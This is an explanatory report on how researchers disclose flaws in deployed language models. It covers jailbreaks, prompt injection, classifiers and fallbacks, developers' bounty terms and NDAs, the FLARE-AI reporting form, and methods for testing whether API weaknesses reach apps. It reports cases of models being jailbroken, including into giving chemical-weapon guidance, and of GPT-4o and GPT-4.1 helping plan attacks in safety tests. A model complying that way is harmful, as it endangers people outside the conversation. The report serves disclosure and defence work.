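# How flaws that outside researchers find in deployed language models are disclosed and recorded in system cards

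## What is a model weakness, and what is a system card?

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it receives, using patterns it learned in training from a very large body of writing. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models and sell access to them. People outside the companies regularly find ways to make a model produce something its developer did not want, and some tell the developer privately before publishing. The developer may then change the model or the software around it, or decide the finding does not matter much. It may also record the finding in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known risks.

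A model-level weakness is a tendency of the trained model itself to give unwanted output, whatever product contains it. A product is what a customer uses, such as a chat app or a coding tool, and it consists of the model plus its instructions, filters, tools and account rules. Outside programmers can also send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), often with fewer protections than the developer's own apps have. The same weakness can therefore be serious in one setting and nearly harmless in another.

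### One request through a deployed system

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic has described its layers in some detail. Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5, in the Claude app, to check some code for security holes.

The account first determines which protections the request will meet. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine how a model behaves). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to a small number of vetted partners, while everyone else gets Fable 5. The app then places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the product's operator, before the programmer's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in its apps gives the model current information and encourages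 certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually.

Classifiers come next. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests or answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that they run on every request to Fable 5. They check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a document the programmer attached can trigger a block even if the typed question would not. The classifiers look for offensive cybersecurity work, much of biology, attempts to copy the model by harvesting its output, and a narrow set of tasks in building rival frontier models.

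If the request passes, the model either answers or declines, because training has also taught it to refuse some requests on its own. A classifier can still cut the answer off partway through. When a classifier blocks a request in the app, the system normally sends it to a less capable Claude Opus model, shows the user a notice, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Developers call this a fallback. The last safeguard is monitoring, in which the company reviews past use for patterns of misuse. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes a similar set of safeguards, made up of trained refusals in the model, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption".

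A programmer who reaches Fable 5 through the API gets some of these layers and has to build others. The classifiers still run, but the system prompt of the Claude apps does not apply, so the customer writes one or goes without. Fallback is off until the customer sets it up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a blocked request comes back as an ordinary successful response, marked as a refusal and usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", which the developer's own software then has to handle. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones had, and largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai. An API customer who wants the same correction apparently has to write it.

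### Vulnerabilities, flaws and jailbreaks

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the public list of security flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. This means an attacker can read what should stay secret, change what should stay fixed, or stop the component from working. Many language model flaws don't fit this definition. For example, a chatbot can give biased advice about job applicants without leaking any data or going offline.

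Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) showed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the CVE system had been an awkward fit for machine learning flaws. They counted two CVE entries for machine learning systems. One was for a fairly ordinary software vulnerability that an attacker reached through a language model. The other was for a product from the security firm Proofpoint, whose scores an attacker could collect to build a copycat model. A different team's method for bypassing the malware detector of Cylance, another security company, received an official note but no CVE number.

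They proposed a wider term, "flaw", which they define as "unexpected model behavior" that falls outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent means the model's stated purpose and expected performance. Scope means the boundaries of its operation, including the limitations its developer has already admitted. Both come from the developer's documentation, so what counts as a flaw depends on that documentation. If a developer promises that an image generator is free of demographic bias, a well-founded demonstration of bias reveals a flaw. Mistral, a French developer, released a base model for others to adapt and embed in larger systems, and its model card was correspondingly sparse. The same kind of demonstration might not reveal a flaw in that model.

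The developer writes the document, so it can shorten its own list of flaws by promising little. Cattell and colleagues would even let a developer exclude known problems that it has no intention or ability to fix within a year. Their scheme includes two safeguards against this. A reporter whose finding the developer rejects can appeal to an independent panel, and a "common use" clause brings a widespread use of the model into scope even if the developer never listed it. Both safeguards depend on somebody setting up and paying for the panel, and the scheme was still a proposal that had not been piloted when the paper was written.

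*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, defines a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies means a report can count even where the developer wrote nothing down, but it also leads to more argument about what the unwritten policy was. The paper uses "incident" only for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The broader definition of a flaw seems more practical for deciding which reports to accept, especially with general-purpose chatbots, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The definition from Cattell and colleagues is better for settling whether a developer has fallen short of what it claimed.

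A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The weakness is whatever in the model or its safeguards allows a jailbreak to work. One weakness may allow many jailbreaks, so a developer can stop one without stopping the others.

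### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Software security has for decades handled such findings through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Publishing too early helps attackers while users have no defence, but never publishing leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

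CERT/CC sets out the steps for cases in which a finder asks for its help:

1. The finder sends CERT/CC a private report. CERT/CC tries to verify it and may decline to assist, for example because the severity is low or staff are short.
2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and plans a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. Until then an embargo holds, meaning an agreed period during which the finder does not publish.
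3. The vendor develops a patch, with help from CERT/CC if necessary. Where possible, other companies that build on the affected software receive the patch privately.
4. CERT/CC or the vendor assigns a CVE number, and the vendor and finder comment on a draft advisory, usually one to two weeks before publication.
5. On the agreed date the parties publish advisories that describe the problem and how to obtain the fix. The entry then passes into the CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database.

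The routine works because it has a deadline. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45-day deadline applies whether or not a patch exists, although active exploitation or an especially serious threat can make the date earlier or later. The finder also keeps control of the information and may publish it alone at any time.

AI researchers have borrowed parts of this practice. In 2023 a team from Google and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat pieces of its training data, reported it privately to OpenAI, and published the finding after 90 days.

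### Where language models differ from software

Whether AI needs separate disclosure rules is still an open question. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, points out that a vendor can keep its old policy as long as it can describe an AI problem as a breach of a traditional security goal, such as an attacker running code on the vendor's machines. The old policy probably works well enough for such problems. It fits less well, for four reasons, when the problem is what the model writes.

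Language model failures are probabilistic. A conventional bug usually either works on a given version of a program or does not, but a language model can answer the same prompt badly on one attempt and properly on the next, and everyone expects some errors. Cattell and colleagues illustrate the effect on reporting with a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is of almost no use to the vendor, and thousands of such reports may only lead to an update of the training data, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. Some outputs, by contrast, are unacceptable to a developer even once. For failures between these extremes, a report needs a sample and a rate, and the developer can object that the finder picked the sample to make the model look bad. Fixes are also described as rates. Anthropic says its response to one reported technique against Fable 5 blocks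 it in over 99% of cases.

One technique may also work on several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues call the underlying problem a universal flaw, and they report that AI researchers came to them more than once with findings that implicated several companies, not knowing where to send them. Under current practice, the finder has to notify each developer separately. When many software products share a faulty component, CERT/CC warns the companies downstream. With language models, there may be no shared component to trace, so somebody has to try the technique on each model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged "Llama 3.3". In an undated statement titled *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic called for a process for developers to disclose risks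 to each other. It said it was piloting one with other AI laboratories, but that best practice was not yet clear.

Repairing a model is slower and less precise than repairing ordinary software. A programmer who finds the faulty line can usually rewrite it, but Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. Training also changes many behaviours at once, so a model can improve on most tests and get worse on a few. Fable 5's handling of self-harm conversations is an example. Anthropic changed the system prompt straight away but left the correction in training to future releases. A problem absent from one version can also return in the next, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically.

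A blocked prompt does not prove that the weakness is gone. A good software patch removes the fault, whereas a new classifier leaves the model unchanged. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show this unusually clearly, because their weights are identical and Mythos 5 can still do what is blocked in Fable 5. A finder who retries an old prompt and gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether Anthropic retrained the model, a classifier recognised the wording, or the attempt was just unlucky. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and Cattell and colleagues observe that the original problem is no longer reproducible after a repair. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. It adds that no software is immune to vulnerabilities either, though software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch.

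### What a system card contains

A software vulnerability ends up in a public list that its vendor does not control. AI also has public databases of incidents and weaknesses, but in 2024 Cattell and colleagues found that these had no process for coordinated disclosure or for vendors to reply. For many findings, the closest thing to an official record is therefore the system card, a document that the developer writes about its own model.

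The model card is the older form of the system card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a standard description of a machine learning model and its intended uses. A system card covers the model together with the parts around it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a language model that can produce hate speech and a second model that detects and stops it. The model card should note that the language model may produce hate speech, and the system card should state that the system blocks it. A reader who has only one of these statements will misjudge either the model or the product. Developers do not use the two names consistently, so a card's title does not reliably indicate what it covers.

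System cards have become long documents, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. It begins with an introduction on training and safeguards, followed by chapters on catastrophic risks (chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour), cybersecurity, harmful requests and mental health, attacks on the model when it acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside contributors include the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. One subsection covers an external bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find faults.

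For each test, Anthropic notes whether it examined Mythos 5, to see what the model can do, or Fable 5, to see what the public gets. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, but Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers send those requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's results on these tasks therefore greatly understate what the underlying model can do.

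A card also gives the developer's view of residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic judged that, with its protections running, the catastrophic risk from already known chemical and biological weapons was low but not negligible. It publishes a separate Risk Report that covers all its models, while the system card covers one release and how that release changes the overall risk assessment. Cards can change after publication. Anthropic's card includes a list of corrections, and OpenAI keeps its card for GPT-6 Astra as a web page with dated additions.

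Cattell and colleagues wanted such a document to include, besides test results, a mission statement, precise measures of performance where possible, and a list of known problems that the developer does not expect to fix soon. An outsider could then check a finding against it to see whether the finding qualified as a flaw. Anthropic divides this material among several documents. Its Usage Policy lists the prohibited uses, a document it calls Claude's constitution describes the values it trains for, and the system card reports the measurements. An outsider who wants to argue that some behaviour of Fable 5 falls outside its intent and scope must first assemble the standard from at least those three texts.

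## Where can outside researchers report a flaw, and on what terms?

Developers treat reports differently depending on what went wrong. A researcher who breaks into a company's servers or reads another customer's data can usually report the flaw through a security programme, and often gets paid. Most of those programmes do not accept reports that the model wrote something harmful. To report that, the researcher may have to apply to a separate programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement to keep the findings secret. Sometimes the only way to report it is through an email address or a thumbs-down button.

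### Anthropic

Anthropic has four routes, and their terms differ a good deal.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | NDA | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bug bounty | Anyone not under US sanctions | Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | None | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Model safety bug bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed biological threat information | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
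| Cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
| Email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | None | Not stated |

Anthropic's security bounty runs on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. The rules Anthropic posted there in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme on the same platform and redirects new reports to the bounty. Finders should get an acknowledgement within three business days. Anthropic supports their right to publish, but asks them not to disclose the flaw until it has given written confirmation. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains almost the same terms. Neither document sets a deadline for this confirmation,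 so finders have no equivalent of CERT/CC's 45-day deadline.

Anthropic sets a deadline for other vendors to fix serious flaws that its models find in their software, but it gives no comparable date to people who report serious flaws to Anthropic. From January 2027, vendors will have 30 days before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic handles the flaws its models find under separate principles, which do not generally cover reports made to the company. The difficulty of repairing a model cannot explain the missing deadline, because the security bounty covers ordinary infrastructure and code.

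Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers biology and offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of the classifiers on the company's most advanced model. Successful applicants sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biological questions, along with free access to a copy of the model and its live classifiers. They can submit jailbreaks at any time, and Anthropic uses an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose almost anything else, including jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

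The cyber programme is much more open. Anthropic announced it in the summer of 2026, after the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) summarises its terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, but submissions are unpaid. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

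The two of them think outside pressure, rather than the size of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones. The timing fits, but there is also a reason to treat the two fields differently. Defenders can use a published software flaw to protect themselves, while it is harder to see how the public could protect itself with a working method for getting weapons advice. That would justify keeping the method secret, but not an NDA that also covers the fact that somebody found one.

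The email route is the least clearly defined. The website policy lists a user-safety address for jailbreaks, and the HackerOne rules list a different one. Anthropic wrote its promises about acknowledgement and publication for security vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether they also cover jailbreaks reported by email.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI takes security reports through Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. Researchers from the security company Hacktron AI, with Claude's help, chained together several weaknesses in about 72 hours and reached an OpenAI employee's account and a software repository. They reported the weaknesses through OpenAI's security programme and received $6,500, according to Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI*, which relies on earlier press reports.

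Any user can report harmful answers to OpenAI through a web form. OpenAI also runs a bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher must be accepted into the bounty programme and sign an NDA that covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and may not share anything with outsiders without express consent. When OpenAI announced a round for its GPT-5.5 model, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants had no recourse after a rejection and that nobody outside the programme had a responsible way to report flaws.

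Google's AI bounty covers security problems. Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts only three of the four categories of prompt attack it recognises and directs content violations to other channels, which are mostly inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these channels and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or file a legal complaint about unlawful content. They received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down and had no way to follow the report, while Google says on the legal form that it may take no action. Both channels take reports about a particular response, so a researcher has nowhere to explain a method that works on many questions.

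Meta excludes jailbreaks and model content from its disclosure programme. SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, does too, but its bounty rules direct "model issues" to a safety email address. The company does not explain in those rules how it handles the reports it receives there.

Google's and OpenAI's terms for publishing are harder to determine than Anthropic's. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that Google's and OpenAI's security programmes have a path to public disclosure, but OpenAI's content form does not. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's older HackerOne form was one of them, but Google's form and both of OpenAI's were not.

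### The wider industry

Smaller companies often have no reporting route. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, three researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 vendors, taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, and the web. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They sorted the AI passages by subject, after checking that two people working separately classified a sample of 100 in much the same way. They also used archived copies of the policies to track changes up to August 2025.

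Researchers found that 36% of the vendors they studied had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that build models, only 8% lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI.

Whether a policy accepted a flaw depended heavily on how it described the flaw. Policies put unauthorised access to data in scope in all nine mentions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text the model reads, in 10 of 14. They put jailbreaks in scope in 3 of 11 mentions and hallucinations in 1 of 7. These counts are too small to give meaningful percentages, but the pattern fits the large developers' policies. Ten vendors also ran private programmes whose scope the researchers could not see, and some may well accept jailbreaks.

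A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. The study puts 44% of the vendors in this group. One of them, the coding-tool company Cursor, had fixed a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code on a user's machine, but the finder could not have known in advance whether Cursor would accept the report. Conversely, the study counts Google, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters" of AI reports, although all three exclude jailbreaks from their main security programmes. The label is based on clear rules and encouragement to report, so it does not reliably show whether a vendor will accept a particular jailbreak.

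A customer who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant or other product built on another company's model may not know which company trained that model. The Edinburgh researchers want vendors of such products either to forward reports to the model's developer or to name the AI services they depend on and point to the right reporting policy.

### Why developers exclude jailbreaks and require secrecy

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. It also considers a disclosure programme the wrong way to handle them, because fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. OpenAI has similarly argued that model problems are not standalone faults that it can fix directly, and Meta has pointed out that they cannot be reproduced consistently.

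The argument about the user's own session works for someone who coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but it is weak for weapons instructions, which put people outside the session at risk. The point about repairs is stronger, because a company that cannot remove the underlying weakness could end up paying for one variation after another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise, because some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, this is a reason not to offer a bounty or promise a repair date, and a company can still have somebody read the reports. OpenAI evidently finds some jailbreaks worth paying for, since it runs a bounty for the most dangerous kind.

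Confidentiality is easier to accept, at least until the developer has had time to respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with that much. Secrecy after the fix also has some justification, because a full description of the old method could help somebody find a new one. Anthropic's ban on sharing its biological test questions seems sensible too, since the questions are a list of dangerous things to ask.

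But the current NDAs go further than these reasons require. They have no end date, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same problem. By contrast, Anthropic's own security policy encourages researchers to report a shared vulnerability to every affected company, and Anthropic promises in it never to restrict this. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

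Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. The finder would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw. This would protect most of what an attacker could use while letting the public learn that a safeguard had failed. They also propose that developers publish their grading rules and keep their programmes open all year.

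### What happened to some reports

Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

This is a single report, described by the person who sent it, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. Still, a finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company has fixed the problem, is working on it, or never read the message, so has no good way to decide when it is safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of legal liability may be part of the reason for the silence.

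Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, and he and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to it but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable themselves and don't guarantee that they will act. To get attention for some findings, the two have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams, which most researchers cannot do. Both men look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better channels, so they are not neutral. But they have used the existing channels, and the restrictive terms they complain about appear in the companies' own documents.

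More recently, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December article on a Greek technology site, relayed a researcher's unconfirmed claim that Anthropic does not answer emails about its mistakes and that a jailbreak still works. The researcher and collaborators from CERT at Carnegie Mellon had described several ways around Claude's safeguards in July. If the claim is accurate, even working with CERT, an established coordinator, did not get the researcher a reply.

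### A standard report, safe harbour and a coordination centre

In 2025, Longpre and a large group of researchers proposed borrowing more from software security. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, attributes the poor state of AI flaw reporting to weak norms for reporting flaws, too few places to send reports, and a lack of legal protection for outside testers. It proposes a standard flaw report, protections for researchers alongside bounties for flaws, and a centre to pass reports on.

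The standard report would spare finders from rewriting the same facts for every recipient. A later comparison by Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms vary widely. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields, and a form run by MITRE has 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the finder accessed it, since Claude, for example, behaves differently across modes and products. On most forms, finders enter only the model's name or put the rest in a free-text box. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

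Testing a model's safeguards means asking for things that the usage rules forbid, so a researcher could lose an account or, in principle, be sued. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows stated rules. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and it does not commit to leaving the researcher's account open. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, so a jailbreaker outside the special programmes cannot be sure of any protection.

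In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Governments have also begun to encourage these clauses. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), in July 2026 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on running a disclosure programme that includes safe harbour language.

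The coordination centre would pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies. The recipients would include the company that trained the model and companies that build products on it, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models summarises the proposal.

Whether other developers learn of a reported flaw currently depends on the finder or on private arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Members may be sharing reports privately, but an outside finder cannot check this and would be unwise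 to assume that telling one company has alerted the rest.

### How FLARE-AI carries a report

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is an attempt to build part of that system. It is a free, open-source web form for flaws in any general-purpose AI system, and it works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime.
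2. The reporter describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and up to 30 are available. The form shows only those that fit the earlier answers, and it brings up the policies of the product concerned so that the reporter can point to the rule the behaviour may have broken.
3. The form turns the answers into a file that both people and computers can read. The reporter can download it and stop there, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
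4. If the reporter wants to send it, the form suggests recipients based on the systems involved. These can include several developers, public databases of AI incidents, and security agencies. The reporter chooses among them, and the system is designed to deliver the report to each one automatically.

Outside researchers can report a flaw to CERT/CC, among other recipients. The report enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to manage software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team then review the report and, if they think it warrants action, take it through CERT/CC's usual disclosure process with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models.

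This could help most with flaws that resemble ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a prompt injection that leaks data from many products. It is less certain what CERT/CC would do with a report of a chatbot giving biased advice, which does not fit the CVE definition. The FLARE-AI form accepts such reports, but that does not oblige any recipient to act on them. Sending a report to many places also lets more people know about an unfixed flaw, and Longpre and colleagues warn that someone could abuse the system if it lacks proper access controls.

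The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would check submitters' identities, grade each finding against a common standard, and notify the affected companies and governments under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers pay into, and release figures on how long each developer took to fix its flaws. This would require money and the developers' cooperation, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as only a first step towards it.

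FLARE-AI has seen little real use so far. While designing it, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing options led to changes. The sessions tested whether people could fill in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research whether developers fix anything sooner as a result.

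The public version was still a demonstration when it opened. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced the file and a list of places to send it, but left the sending to the reporter. They did not say how many reports it had received or give an example of a flaw that a developer had fixed because of one.

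## How can an evaluator tell whether a model weakness reaches the products people use?

Researchers often look for weaknesses through the API, because a program can send the same request hundreds of times and save every answer. Most people use a model through an app. A high failure rate through the API shows that the model has a weakness, but the app's filters and instructions may keep it from reaching users. To find out, an evaluator has to test the app too, and some of what happens inside the app is visible only to the developer.

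### The Anthropic and OpenAI exchange of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the largest test, a Claude-based agent played the user in simulated conversations and could also write the system prompt. Claude Opus 4 produced the misuse scores by grading roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

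Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including planning attacks, when the system prompt encouraged it. In most cases, a direct request was enough. The researchers ran all the tests through the public developer API, and OpenAI had relaxed some of the API's filters so that the filters would not interrupt the work. They warned that many of their results would not carry over to ChatGPT, because OpenAI can give the app extra instructions and safety filters that the API lacks.

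OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in much the same way, through a public API with some safeguards relaxed. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, but the test measured refusals trained into the models. OpenAI cautioned that its results came from deliberately difficult settings and did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

These choices were reasonable because both companies wanted to study the models. The results also matter to anyone who builds on the API. But the exercise doesn't show whether a ChatGPT user could have obtained the same help, because nobody ran the conversations in ChatGPT. They could have been tried there, since OpenAI says the four models it supplied were powering ChatGPT at the time.

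### How to check a product

A fuller check takes six steps:

1. **Reproduce the weakness through the API.** The evaluator runs each prompt many times and counts failures out of all attempts. Some harmless requests on the same subject should go in as well, to show later whether a product blocks the harm or simply refuses the whole topic.
2. **Fix the model version and settings.** This means choosing a dated version if the developer offers one, and recording the date, the system prompt, the level of reasoning and any tools.
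3. **Run the same cases in each product as an ordinary user.** The evaluator uses a normal account with default settings and starts a new conversation for each attempt. A chat app and a coding tool need separate tests even if they use the same model.
4. **Compare the rates.** The same grading rules have to apply everywhere, and each rate needs a margin of error.
5. **Ask the developer to confirm the result from the inside.** Its logs should show which model answered and which protections acted.
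6. **Repeat everything after the fix.** The repeat should include variations on the original prompts and the harmless requests.

The second step involves some guesswork. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of how language models answer health questions, compared ChatGPT with the corresponding API models. The researchers chose API settings to match what they had observed in the app. For GPT-5.3 Instant, they left the system prompt empty and used no reasoning mode or tools. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they chose high reasoning effort, turned on web search and used the only dated version available. ChatGPT still put a short introduction before every GPT-5.4 answer, and the API did not. In a safety test, an evaluator would have to grade that introduction too, since the user sees it.

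*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about bias and safety through the API and the ChatGPT website, with web search on and off. It deliberately left system prompts and other settings unmatched, so that each version was examined as OpenAI had deployed it. This is the better design for finding out whether a weakness reaches users. Matching the settings becomes useful afterwards, when the evaluator wants to know which part of the product caused the difference in results.

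An ordinary account's history can also affect the results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same prompts got different answers from bare model calls than from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots had adapted to those users. A new account reduces this effect, but few regular users have an account with no history, so it is probably worth testing both new and used accounts.

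A prompt that worked through the API may also fail in the app for trivial reasons. OpenAI had a similar problem in the 2025 exchange. Human testers had developed some of its prompts against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran them unchanged on Claude. It noted that the comparison was not strictly fair, since other models might have weaknesses that these prompts did not test. An evaluator should therefore spend a fixed amount of time adapting the prompts to the app and report those results separately, because a weakness may still be exploitable in the app even if the original prompts fail.

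Automatic grading can also distort the comparison. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude performed on par with o3 once OpenAI accounted for the grader's mistakes. A person should read a sample of the answers from each interface, including some that the grader passed.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a weakness appears in 4% of attempts through the API, and the evaluator then makes 300 attempts in the app without seeing it. That result does not establish that the app is safe.

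If the app's true failure rate is p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

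| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this result if the true rate were 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 12% | 36% |
| 75 | 4% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | about 5 in a million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

The 300 attempts without a failure show that the app fails less often than the API, but its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, a quarter of the API's. At that rate, a million requests of this kind would produce 10,000 failures. A test of only 25 attempts would reveal very little, because more than a third of such tests would show no failures even if the app failed as often as the API. A single failure in n attempts raises the upper bound on the app's failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 attempts.

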